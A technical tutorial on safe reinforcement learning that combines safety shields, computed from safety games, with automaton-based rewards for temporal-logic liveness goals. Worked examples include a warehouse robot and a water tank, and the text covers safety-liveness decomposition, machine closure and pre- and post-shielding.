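# Combining safety shields with automaton-based rewards in reinforcement learning for temporal-logic tasks

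## The problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Some tasks fit this scheme badly. Suppose a warehouse robot must never crash and must keep returning to a charging point for as long as it runs, with no deadline for any particular visit. Temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a run unfolds over time, can express both rules exactly. One way to train the robot is to treat the rules separately. A shield blocks every action that could lead to a crash, and rewards derived from an automaton, a small state machine that tracks progress through the task, guide the robot to the charging point.

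### Why one reward is not enough

The simplest alternative is a single reward that adds a point for each visit to the charger and subtracts a penalty for each crash. However, the learner has to crash to receive the penalty. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, trained a simulated car to drive clockwise around a block, with a penalty and a restart after each collision with a wall. The unshielded car's reward rose during training, but the car was still crashing when the simulation ended. A larger penalty does not always help. In a nine-by-nine grid world from the same paper, the agent with large penalties and no shield failed to reach the reward that the other agents reached. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

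A learner that maximises reward will also accept a penalty for crashing when the gain is large enough. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a delivery drone in a grid where the wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, with a fairly high risk of hitting a building, even though collisions reduced its reward. Penalties sometimes do produce a careful policy. In another demonstration from the survey, with a hostile drone to avoid, the unshielded learner eventually stopped colliding and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but only after collisions that the shielded learner never had.

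A reward per visit has a different fault. It favours frequent visits, which the task does not require. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. The first always makes progress every ten steps. The second makes progress at every step, but fails the task with probability 0.5. If progress means a visit to the charger and each visit earns one point, the first policy averages 0.1 points per step and the second averages 0.5. The learner therefore prefers the second policy, although it fulfils the task only half the time and the first always does.

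Hahn and colleagues also give a small grid world in which the agent must never enter a blue cell and must visit green cells infinitely often, a task of the same form as the robot's. One action at the start guarantees success. Another leads to one green cell with probability p and to a different green cell with probability 1 − p, so success is no longer certain. If p exceeds one half and every accepting step earns the same positive reward, the policy with the highest average reward takes the risky action. The problem remains with finer scores. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a run by the margin by which it satisfies its task, and a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin but sometimes fails can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly.

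### Models, policies and Q-learning

The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, the actions available in each state and, for every state s and action a, a fixed probability of moving to each possible next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For temporal-logic tasks, each state also has labels, such as "crash" or "charge", for the facts that hold there. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that the model allows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may be random and may use the whole history so far.

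If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted return of the run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The learner wants a policy with the highest expected return. Q-learning searches for one without knowing the transition probabilities. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action, which should approach the expected return of taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. After a step from s to s′ under action a, with reward r, the learner updates one entry:

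Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, b))

The maximum ranges over the actions b available in s′, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves.

Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, give conditions under which the whole table converges to the optimal values with probability 1. The MDP must have finitely many states and actions. For every state-action pair, the step sizes at its visits must add up to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. An infinite sum requires infinitely many visits, so the learner has to keep trying every action in every state. Infinitely many visits alone are not enough. If the step size at time t is 1/t and the learner tries some action only at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its step sizes add up to just 2, and the estimate can settle on a wrong value.

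The theorem doesn't restrict how the learner reaches a state, so a trainer may reset the robot after a crash. The usual way to ensure that the learner keeps trying every action is ε-greedy exploration, in which it takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Some published convergence proofs in this field have contained serious errors. For Q-learning, however, *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) verifies convergence in the proof checker Lean for a learner that draws its actions from a fixed policy.

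### Temporal logic and satisfaction probability

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds statements about a run out of the labels and a few operators. X p means that p holds at the next step. p U q, read "p until q", means that q holds now or at some later step and that p holds at every step before then. F p ("eventually") means that p holds now or at some later step, and G p ("always") that p holds now and at every later step. F and G are abbreviations, since F p is the same as true U p, and G p is the same as ¬F ¬p. The robot's task is then

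G ¬crash ∧ G F charge

At every step of the run, the robot is either at the charger or will visit it later, so it visits the charger infinitely often. Reversing the operators gives F G charge, which requires the robot to eventually reach the charger and stay there forever. The operator X is useful for specifying short waiting periods. Alshiekh and colleagues use it for a water tank whose inflow valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. With steps of one second, the rule for closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

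The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run under that policy satisfies the formula. A learner with a temporal-logic task should maximize this probability. All satisfying runs count the same. If the formula requires a robot to charge infinitely often, a run in which it charges every ten steps counts the same as one in which it charges every thousand. A run in which it charges a million times and then never again counts as a failure.

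### End components

Whether the robot charges infinitely often depends on where its run stays in the long term. The parts of an MDP in which a run can stay are called end components. An end component is a set of states together with some of their actions, where these actions never lead out of the set and can take the agent from any state in it to any other. Inside an end component, the agent can follow a policy that keeps it there forever and, with probability 1, tries all the included actions in every state. Under any policy, a run reaches some end component with probability 1.

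A model with three states is enough to show the idea:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| floor | creep | charger with probability 0.5, otherwise floor |
| floor | rush | charger with probability 0.95, otherwise wreck |
| floor | wait | floor |
| charger | leave | floor |
| wreck | stay | wreck |

The floor and the charger form an end component together with the actions creep, wait and leave. If rush were added, they would no longer form one, because rush can lead to the wreck. The wreck with its only action is also an end component, as is the floor with only wait. A run can stay in any of these forever, but the robot can fulfil its task only in the one that contains the charger. The accepting end components in later sections are components of this kind in a larger MDP that also records progress on the task.

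The example also shows how a single reward can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the robot's only reward is one point for each arrival at the charger. If it always creeps, its expected return V from the floor satisfies V = 0.5(1 + γ²V) + 0.5γV; if it always rushes, V = 0.95(1 + γ²V). At γ = 0.9 the expected return is 3.45 for creeping and 4.12 for rushing, so the policy with the highest return is to rush. Yet the robot survives n rushes with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows, so rushing has a satisfaction probability of 0, while creeping has one of 1. At γ = 0.99 the expected return is 33.4 for creeping and 13.8 for rushing, so which policy has the higher return depends on the discount factor, which is not part of the task.

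A crash penalty of more than about 3.1 points would also make creeping the better choice at γ = 0.9. But the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the learner to try rush on the floor infinitely often. One rush in twenty ends in a wreck, so a learner that literally met this condition would crash infinitely often while learning to avoid crashes.

### A shield for one half, rewards for the other

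A shield removes rush from the robot's available actions. An engineer computes the shield before training, using the rule about crashes and a model of the environment, by solving a game that assumes the worst behaviour the model permits. If the model is right, the robot never rushes, during training or afterwards. But a robot that waits on the floor forever is also safe, and it never charges. The automaton-based rewards must therefore get it to the charger, but they no longer need to balance visits against crashes. The shield enforces the safety property, any violation of which shows in some finite part of the run. The rewards encourage the robot to satisfy the liveness property, which cannot be violated in a finite part of the run because a good continuation always remains logically possible.

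The two techniques were developed separately. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to learning agents in 2017, though the survey dates the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018. An early method for automaton-based rewards used Rabin automata, which have both good and bad transitions. Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that this method could miss the best policy, and replaced the Rabin automata with limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs), which accept a run if it visits marked parts of the automaton infinitely often. Further work up to 2020 refined the automata and the reward schemes.

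Much of the work that combines safety and liveness dates from 2025 and 2026. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that also push an already trained policy towards recurring goals. The strength of the push is adjustable and can rise when, for instance, a robot's battery runs low. The shield in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recurring goals achievable from every state the agent visits, as long as the environment behaves as assumed, but leaves it to the agent to achieve them. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) split the task's automaton into safety constraints and subgoals because they consider penalties and halted training runs too brittle for complex robots. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement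 Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) includes tasks that require visiting each of two goals infinitely often, and uses a learned model of the environment to make training safer.

Q-learning is proven to converge if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, but a shield blocks some actions. The shielded robot never rushes, so the table entry for rushing on the floor never changes. Alshiekh and colleagues answer that the shield and the environment together form a new MDP, to which the existing convergence theorems apply. If they are right, the learner converges to an optimum of the new MDP, which may be worse than the optimum of the original. Suppose the robot could not creep and had to visit the charger only once. Rushing once would then succeed with probability 0.95, and the shield would reduce that probability to zero. We therefore need to ask whether learning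 still converges under the shield and what it converges to.

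## Splitting a specification into a safety part and a liveness part

The robot's task, G ¬crash ∧ G F charge, is already split into one clause for the shield and one for the rewards. Many specifications are harder to split, because a single clause may forbid one thing and require another, or two clauses may together forbid something that neither forbids alone. We need exact definitions to split them correctly.

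### Definitions and the decomposition theorem

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as a set of infinite runs. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a run in P. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to a run in P. "Never crash" is a safety property because once a crash occurs, no continuation can satisfy it. "Charge infinitely often" is a liveness property because a robot that has not charged for a million steps could still charge infinitely often afterwards.

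These definitions cover all sequences of states, including those the environment makes impossible. A wrecked robot cannot charge, but G F charge is still a liveness property because the formula does not rule out charging after a wreck.

The robot's full task is neither a safety nor a liveness property, and the only property that is both is the set of all runs. However, Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof constructs both. The safety closure of P, written cl(P), contains every run whose finite prefixes can all be continued to runs in P. It is the smallest safety property that contains P. For the liveness part, let L contain the runs in P together with all runs outside cl(P):

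L = P ∪ ¬cl(P)

cl(P) ∩ L = (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ ¬cl(P)) = P

It remains to show that L is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence u. If u has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If u has no continuation in P, then no run that starts with u belongs to cl(P), so every continuation of u is in L.

*Probably Safe or Live* (2014) uses the same construction for probabilistic systems, and *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) proves a version for properties that give each run a value instead of a yes or no. In that version, a run's value is the smaller of its safety value and its liveness value.

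### Sorting the clauses

In practice, an engineer starts from a formula rather than a set of runs. The engineer first splits the formula at every "and", using the equivalence of G(p ∧ q) and G p ∧ G q, and then pushes each negation inwards until it is directly in front of a label, which turns ¬F crash into G ¬crash. Logicians call the result positive normal form.

A simple test then finds most safety clauses. A formula in this form is a safety property if X and G are its only temporal operators, as Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic note in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021). *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) cites a theorem by Sistla that allows a wider range of formulas, including those with a weak until. The formula p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. The test can't allow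 the ordinary until, because it can express the liveness property F p as true U p.

A formula that fails the test may still be a safety property. For instance, (p U q) ∨ G p contains an ordinary until but is equivalent to p W q. The engineer therefore has to check each failing clause against the definitions, asking whether some finite prefix of a run could violate it permanently and whether an infinite run could violate it without such a prefix. If both answers are yes, the clause is mixed and needs rewriting.

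| Clause | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬crash | never crash | safety |
| G ¬(d ∧ X d) | never spend two steps in a row in cell d | safety |
| G F charge | charge infinitely often | liveness |
| F G c | eventually stay in region c forever | liveness |
| G(request → F serve) | serve every request eventually | liveness |
| ¬a U b | no a until b, and b must come | mixed |

Take the last row, and let a mean that the robot is in a certain aisle and b that it has received a permit. If the robot enters the aisle before it has a permit, it has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can repair this. If it stays out of the aisle but never receives a permit, it has also broken the rule, although no finite part of the run proves it. The clause therefore splits into

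¬a U b = (¬a W b) ∧ F b

The weak until is the safety part, and F b is the liveness part. The weak until is also the closure of the original clause, because a finite history can be continued to a success exactly when the robot has not entered the aisle too early. The theorem's construction would give a weaker liveness part, which also accepts runs where the robot enters too early and never gets a permit. A working shield prevents those runs, so the two liveness parts are interchangeable under it. F b is easier to turn into an automaton.

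### Deadlines

"Charge eventually" is a liveness property, but "charge within five steps" is a safety property. Once the robot has gone five steps without charging, the violation is final. The syntactic test agrees, because the deadline needs only "or" and X:

charge ∨ X charge ∨ XX charge ∨ XXX charge ∨ XXXX charge ∨ XXXXX charge

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts "answer every request within five time units" among the properties a shield can enforce. In *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, Abadi and Lamport (1994) express a maximum delay as a rule that the clock never passes the deadline before the required action happens.

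A shield could enforce the whole specification if every liveness requirement had a deadline. But a deadline is stricter than the original requirement, and the environment may make it impossible to guarantee. The earlier robot, which creeps from the floor to the charger with probability 0.5 per step, charges infinitely often with probability 1. But on each trip it misses a five-step deadline with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so over infinitely many trips it will miss one with probability 1. A shield that assumes worst-case outcomes has no acceptable action to allow on the floor.

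Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, defends liveness on similar practical grounds. Proving that a program eventually stops is easier than proving that it stops within a time limit, and a program that never stops will miss any limit. In theory, the guarantee is useless on its own, since the program could take a billion years to stop. An engineer should introduce a deadline when the specific time limit matters, and then check that the robot can meet it.

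### How a split can hide a safety demand

Suppose the specification has two clauses about docking:

G(docked → X docked) ∧ G F ¬docked

The first clause requires a robot that has docked to stay docked, which is a safety property. The second requires the robot to be undocked infinitely often, which is a liveness property. Together they imply G ¬docked, because a robot that docks once can never be undocked again. But a shield built from the first clause alone allows the robot to dock and then keeps it docked forever, so the task fails regardless of the reward.

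Sorting clause by clause can even miss the safety part entirely. Alpern and Schneider also proved that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. Their construction lets us write "never crash" as

(G ¬crash ∨ F G charge) ∧ (G ¬crash ∨ F G ¬charge)

Each bracket is a liveness property because, after a crash, the robot could in principle still satisfy one by staying at the charger forever and the other by staying away from it forever. It cannot do both, so the whole formula is equivalent to G ¬crash. An engineer who looked at the brackets separately would see no need for a shield.

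Conflicts like the one in that formula can arise by accident. Abadi and Lamport describe a message queue that must wait at least a certain time before it sends a message and must send it by a certain deadline. If the deadline comes before the minimum wait is over, time cannot advance past the deadline once a message has arrived. Adding the liveness requirement that time advances forever leaves only runs in which no message ever arrives, although whoever wrote the timing rules for output surely did not mean to forbid input.

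In a less obvious case from Lamport, two processes share a resource, and each raises a flag and then waits until the other's flag is down. If both raise their flags, they wait forever. Requiring each process to eventually take a step whenever it can rules out this deadlock only by forbidding one process from raising its flag at the wrong moment.

### Machine closure and the repair

The condition that excludes such surprises is called machine closure. Abadi and Lamport introduced it in 1988 in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*. A safety property S and another property L form a machine-closed pair if every finite run that satisfies S can be continued to an infinite run that satisfies both S and L. Equivalently,

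cl(S ∧ L) = S

This condition means that L adds no prohibitions beyond those in S. The docking clauses fail it because the closure of their conjunction is G ¬docked, which is stricter than the first clause.

The equation also shows how to fix this, which is to build the shield from cl(S ∧ L) instead of S. This does not change the task. Every run in the closure satisfies S, so a run that satisfies cl(S ∧ L) and L also satisfies S and L. Conversely, every run that satisfies S and L is in the closure. The new pair is machine closed because every finite prefix of a run in the closure can be extended to a run that satisfies S and L.

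An algorithm can compute the safety part from a Büchi automaton for the whole conjunction. It deletes every state from which no accepting run exists, then makes all the remaining states accepting. For the docking task, the original automaton has one state for a robot that has never docked and another for a robot that has. No accepting run starts from the second state, so the deletion leaves a single state with a loop for ¬docked. In this case the shield enforces the entire task, so the rewards don't have to enforce any of it.

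Computer scientists have disagreed about whether specifications should always be machine closed. Dederichs and Weber argued in 1990 that they should. In *Preserving Liveness*, Abadi, Alpern and colleagues (1991) agreed that most reasonable specifications have this form, but thought it neither desirable nor possible to forbid the others, some of which are simpler to state. Lamport, replying to Schultz in the online discussion *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure* (2020), said that a description of what a system should do need not be machine closed, but a description of how the system does it should be. A shield belongs with the second kind of description because it has to decide at every step which actions to allow.

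Lamport also warned there that a specification is probably wrong if it fails the condition without its writer knowing. The repair preserves what the formula means, which may differ from what the engineer intended. If the closure of a docking task is "never dock", the engineer should probably correct the clauses before building anything.

Machine closure also depends on what the specification includes. Schultz describes an agent on a grid that must reach the top right corner, may move only up or right, and must not enter a region near the top. The agent can get stuck in a corner beside that region. If the specification contains the map and the movement rules, the closure forbids the moves that lead into the trap. If the map and rules appear only in the model of the environment, the formula can be machine closed even though the environment makes the task impossible from some safe states. *Checking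 Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* uses a related notion, relative liveness, to evaluate a requirement against a given set of runs. If that set consists of the runs the environment allows, relative liveness also exposes such traps.

### What to leave out of the shield

Not every safety property belongs in the shield. A shield enforces its rules unconditionally, so each rule in it takes priority over the whole liveness part. A reasonable test is whether the engineer would rather see the robot never charge again than break the rule once. "Never hit a person" passes this test, but "never brush against a cardboard box" probably doesn't, and a small penalty is enough for it. Violating the box rule does almost no harm, so it matters little that the learner has to break the rule to find out about the penalty, which is the usual objection to penalties.

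Strict enforcement can reduce performance even when the rule is serious. In the survey's windy grid, a shield that allowed no risk of collision sent the delivery drone on the longest route around a building and lowered its final reward. Shields that tolerated a collision risk of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings, and it learned faster than with the strict shield or with no shield.

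Writing a preference as a safety rule can make the task impossible. Suppose the operators would like the robot to avoid the east aisle because it is busy, and the specification includes G ¬east. If the only charger is at the end of that aisle, the shield stops the robot from reaching it, so the robot can't complete its task. Such a rule can also make the shield harder to compute. According to the survey, a shield's model can leave out features that don't affect safety, such as temperature. A rule about preferring cool aisles, however, would require the model to include temperature.

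A preference fits better in an ordinary reward that ranks below the task. Bozkurt and colleagues do this with a lexicographic order in which safety comes first, the remaining temporal-logic task second and a performance reward third. In their grid world, the learned policy occasionally took random actions to keep visiting a required cell. It still earned a return of about 85 out of a possible 88 or so.

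Some requirements contain both a rule and a preference. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* considers a system that should keep its average response time low and never exceed a maximum response time. The maximum is the safety part, and the average is the liveness part because no finite portion of an infinite run determines its average. A shield can enforce the maximum while the rewards encourage a low average.

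### Keeping the safety part in the reward automaton

There is a good case for giving the reward automaton the whole formula, even though it could track the liveness part alone once the shield enforces the safety part. According to the survey, a shield will not protect against a state that its model wrongly treats as harmless. In the permit example, if the shield fails and the robot enters the aisle too early, an automaton for F b still rewards it for getting a permit later, whereas an automaton for ¬a U b moves to a rejecting state and gives no further reward. The learner can then at least discover that the run failed. This helps only after a violation, so it doesn't replace a correct shield.

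Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use both layers. They write the task as "always safe" together with a general goal and derive the rewards from an automaton for the whole formula. A separate layer corrects actions that would take the robot out of the safe set. They also use the automaton's record of violations and the size of these corrections to steer the learner towards actions that need no correction. They assume that the goal and the safety rule do not conflict. That assumption would be false for a specification like the docking task, and an engineer would have to compute the closure to find out.

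The main argument against keeping the safety part is that it adds states. Bozkurt and colleagues, who use no shield because their environment is unknown, combine a five-by-six grid with a three-state safety automaton and a three-state task automaton. This gives up to 270 states, compared with 90 without the safety automaton. With a shield, the increase is often smaller. A shield for a rule such as "never spend three steps in a row in cell d" must track whether the robot was in d at the previous step, and the learner's state must include that information anyway because it determines which actions are available. The reward automaton can use the same information. As long as the shield works, the run never reaches the rejecting state, and the safety part has no effect on the rewards.

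## Building the shield and connecting it to the learner

Once the engineer has a safety clause with no hidden requirements, an algorithm can turn it into a shield. Current tools follow the outline of the 2017 construction by Alshiekh and colleagues. The algorithm combines the safety clause with a model of how the environment can respond to actions, forming a game. It then finds the states from which the agent can win and allows only actions that keep the agent in those states.

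Their running example is the water tank mentioned earlier, whose inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The tank holds 100 litres of hot water and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second in either case. A heater keeps the water warm, and nobody knows in advance how its energy use depends on the water level. The learner must learn to save energy, while the shield enforces the rules about the level and the valve.

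### The safety automaton and the abstraction

The algorithm first translates the safety clause into a safety automaton, a deterministic state machine that reads the current labels and action at every step and enters an error state as soon as the run violates the clause. Every LTL safety formula has such an automaton, but the construction in *Lecture 4*, from a Utrecht University course, can produce one whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The tank's automaton is small because it only tracks the valve's setting and whether that setting has lasted one, two or at least three seconds.

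Rules about motion also need memory. A speed limit compares two successive positions, and a limit on acceleration compares three. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, show that a shield for a rule about k + 1 successive positions needs to store only the last k, because the next position completes the comparison. They also prove that less memory is not enough in general.

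The second ingredient is the abstraction, an automaton that describes which sequences of labels and actions the environment can produce. It must include every behaviour that can occur, but it may also include some that never do, so the engineer doesn't need to know the environment exactly. For the tank, the engineer only needs to know that the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second with it closed. The abstraction doesn't include the heater. It can also be finite when the environment has infinitely many states, as a tank with a continuous water level does.

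### The safety game

A state of the safety game pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round, an opponent playing the environment picks the next label, the agent picks an action, and both automata move accordingly. The agent wins if the safety automaton never enters its error state. It also wins if the opponent makes a move that the abstraction rules out, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. The game for the tank has 602 states, counting all errors as one state and all wins due to ruled-out moves as another.

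The safety winning region, W, contains the states from which the agent can avoid the error forever, whatever the opponent does. To find W, the algorithm starts with a set of dangerous states that contains only the error state. It then repeatedly adds every state in which the opponent can reach a dangerous state whichever action the agent takes, until the set stops growing. The states outside this set form W. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

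The tank's states illustrate this, with levels counted in whole litres. An empty tank is an error. If the level is 1 litre and the valve must stay closed for one more second, the tank could run empty, so this state is dangerous. A level of 2 litres with two such seconds left is also dangerous, because it can lead to the first state. Suppose instead that the level is 3 litres and the valve has been open for a while. If the agent closes the valve, it must stay closed for three seconds, and after one second the tank could be in the dangerous state with 2 litres and two seconds left. Keeping the valve open is safe, because at least as much water flows in as out. The state therefore belongs to W, but the shield must not let the agent close the valve there.

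In general, if g is the current state of the game, ℓ the current label and δ(g, ℓ, a) the next state after action a, the shield allows

allowed(g, ℓ) = {a : δ(g, ℓ, a) ∈ W}

For the tank, this gives the following rules:

| Valve | Level in litres | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| closed for at least 3 seconds | 1 | open |
| closed for at least 3 seconds | 2 to 93 | open or keep closed |
| closed for at least 3 seconds | 94 to 99 | keep closed |
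| open for at least 3 seconds | 1 to 3 | keep open |
| open for at least 3 seconds | 4 to 97 | close or keep open |
| open for at least 3 seconds | 98 or 99 | close |
| changed less than 3 seconds ago | any safe level | keep the setting |

Alshiekh and colleagues report two of these limits. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, and it never lets the agent open the valve above 93 litres. The second limit follows from the three-second rule. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the level can rise by at most 6 litres, to 99, before the agent may close it again. From 94 litres, it could reach 100. The other limits in the table follow from the same arithmetic.

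The shield never deadlocks, meaning that it always leaves the agent at least one allowed action. The algorithm removes from W any state that has a label for which no action leads back into W, because the opponent could choose that label and reach a dangerous state whatever the agent did. Every state left in W therefore has an allowed action for every label, and that action leads to a state in W, where the same argument applies.

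This proof assumes that the run starts in W and that the environment behaves as the abstraction permits. If the starting state is outside W, no shield exists, and the engineer has to relax the rule or change the system. If the abstraction is wrong, the agent can leave W during operation. The survey therefore recommends a fallback for states outside W, such as braking or landing. The software library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* falls back to the actions with the lowest computed risk.

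Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second. They then trained two learners on a simulated tank, one with Q-learning and one with SARSA, a related algorithm. Both learners found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but much sooner with it. The simulation was small, and its energy use depended only on the state, so the result is weak evidence of how large the speed-up would be elsewhere.

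### Minimal interference

The shield should leave the agent as much freedom as safety permits. A shield has minimal interference if it blocks an action only when allowing that action would make the safety clause impossible to guarantee. Cano and colleagues express the same idea with strategies that may allow several actions at once. Such a strategy is maximally permissive if it guarantees safety and allows every run that any other safe strategy allows.

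Safety games have a maximally permissive strategy because the condition for staying safe applies to each step separately. If two actions both lead into W, the shield can allow both, and any mixture of such choices keeps the run in W. This argument no longer works when the rule tolerates some probability of failure. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield for such rules can always be both safe and maximally permissive.

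"Minimal" here is relative to the abstraction. If the shield blocks an action, the opponent could force a violation after that action using only behaviour that the abstraction permits. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP in which all of this behaviour has positive probability. This MDP is consistent with everything the agent has seen so far, and in it the blocked action carries a risk of violation whatever the learner does afterwards. A shield that has to work in every environment covered by the abstraction must therefore block the action.

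The shield may block actions that are safe in the actual environment. If the tank's pipe never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres for three seconds raises the level to at most 98.5 litres. The shield still blocks this action because its model allows for 2 litres per second. The engineer has to improve the model to give the learner more freedom. Even with an exact model, a minimally interfering shield may block most of the available actions if most carry some small risk.

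### Why only the transition graph matters

The game models chance as an opponent, even though the robot's environment is not adversarial. This pessimistic assumption does not make the shield stricter than necessary if the MDP is finite and the clause must hold with certainty.

A policy that satisfies the safety clause with probability 1 satisfies it on every run the policy can produce. If one of those runs violated the clause, the violation would already show in some finite part of the run. That part has positive probability, since its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The policy would then violate the clause with positive probability, which is a contradiction. The policy would therefore stay safe even if an opponent picked the outcomes. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, use this argument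 to show that only the set of possible successors of each action matters.

If the engineer knows the MDP's possible transitions exactly, the allowed actions in a state s are therefore

{a : every s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 is in W}

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under a. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define their safe actions in the same way. To build the game, the engineer can delete the probabilities from the MDP and let the opponent choose among the remaining transitions. Several safety clauses that must all hold do not make this much harder. As Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2016), in *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds*, note, they reduce to a single clause, and an algorithm can solve the result in linear time for MDPs as well as for ordinary graphs.

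The shield would still block the robot from rushing if the risk of a crash were one in a billion instead of 5%. The engineer therefore needs to know whether a crash is possible, but not how likely it is. Leaving a possible transition out of the model can make the shield unsafe, while including one that can't happen only makes it stricter.

For liveness, however, treating chance as an opponent would wrongly suggest that the robot can't complete its task. Creeping gets the robot to the charger with probability 1, but an opponent who picked the outcomes could make every attempt fail and keep the robot on the floor forever. Such a run is possible, but it has probability 0, and no finite part of it violates the liveness clause.

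### Pre-shielding

The same winning region can be used for a pre-shield or a post-shield, but the two differ in what the learner experiences. Heck and colleagues convert a post-shield into a pre-shield by allowing exactly the choices the post-shield would leave unchanged, and convert a pre-shield into a post-shield by replacing exactly the choices the pre-shield forbids.

A pre-shield gives the learner the allowed actions before each choice, usually as a mask, which is a list with one true-or-false entry per action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning, two common algorithms based on neural networks, have versions that accept a mask. The survey's demonstrations used masked PPO. Pre-shielding can be hard to add to an algorithm that has no masked version.

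In tabular Q-learning, the mask has to apply to the update rule as well as to the choice of action, so that the maximum in the rule ranges only over the actions the shield allows in the next state. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) restricts the maximum this way for a flight controller. Suppose that every step gives a reward of −1 and that all table entries start at zero. The learner never tries a blocked action, so that action's entry stays at zero, while the entries for allowed actions fall below zero as they are updated. An unrestricted maximum would then pick the blocked action's zero, and the learner would overestimate the value of reaching that state.

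### Post-shielding

A post-shield lets the learner choose any action, passes allowed actions on to the environment and replaces the others. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. But the engineer has to decide which action the shield should use as a replacement and how the learner should record the replacement.

In the 2017 construction, the replacement is an arbitrary but fixed allowed action. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a variant in which the learner submits a ranking of actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked allowed action, and picks one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer's library lets the user choose a standard action such as braking, the lowest-risk action, or the allowed action with the highest Q-value. The survey also suggests substituting an action similar to the one the learner chose.

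*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that a post-shield is minimal whichever safe strategy supplies its replacements, so minimal interference doesn't determine which strategy to use. If our robot chooses to rush, a shield that makes it creep and one that makes it wait are equally minimal. However, if the robot keeps choosing to rush, it will reach the charger under the first shield but stay on the floor forever under the second. The engineer should therefore consider the liveness part when choosing replacements, although the safety game doesn't require it.

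Now suppose that the robot chooses to rush, the shield makes it creep, and it reaches the charger and earns a point. The learner can credit creeping with the point, since that is what the robot did. For the rejected action, Alshiekh and colleagues offer two options:

- The learner records a punishment for rushing. It can then learn to avoid rushing without ever crashing, though nothing guarantees that its final policy contains no unsafe actions.
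- The learner records the same point for rushing. Rushing then looks as good as creeping and may well end up in the final policy, where the shield will keep replacing it.

With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training. With a ranking, the learner can make several such updates in one step, because it can also record a result for each unsafe action ranked above the one the shield executed.

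The survey recommends tying the reward to the executed action, because replacements can otherwise break the link between an action and its result. Oh and colleagues instead treat the shield as part of the environment. Their learner needs no information about the shield and records each result under the action it chose. When the shield replaces "rush" with "creep", the two actions therefore have the same effect. This is consistent as long as the shield always replaces an action in the same way in the same state, a condition that also matters for convergence. If the replacement varied during training, the entry for "rush" would mix the results of different actions.

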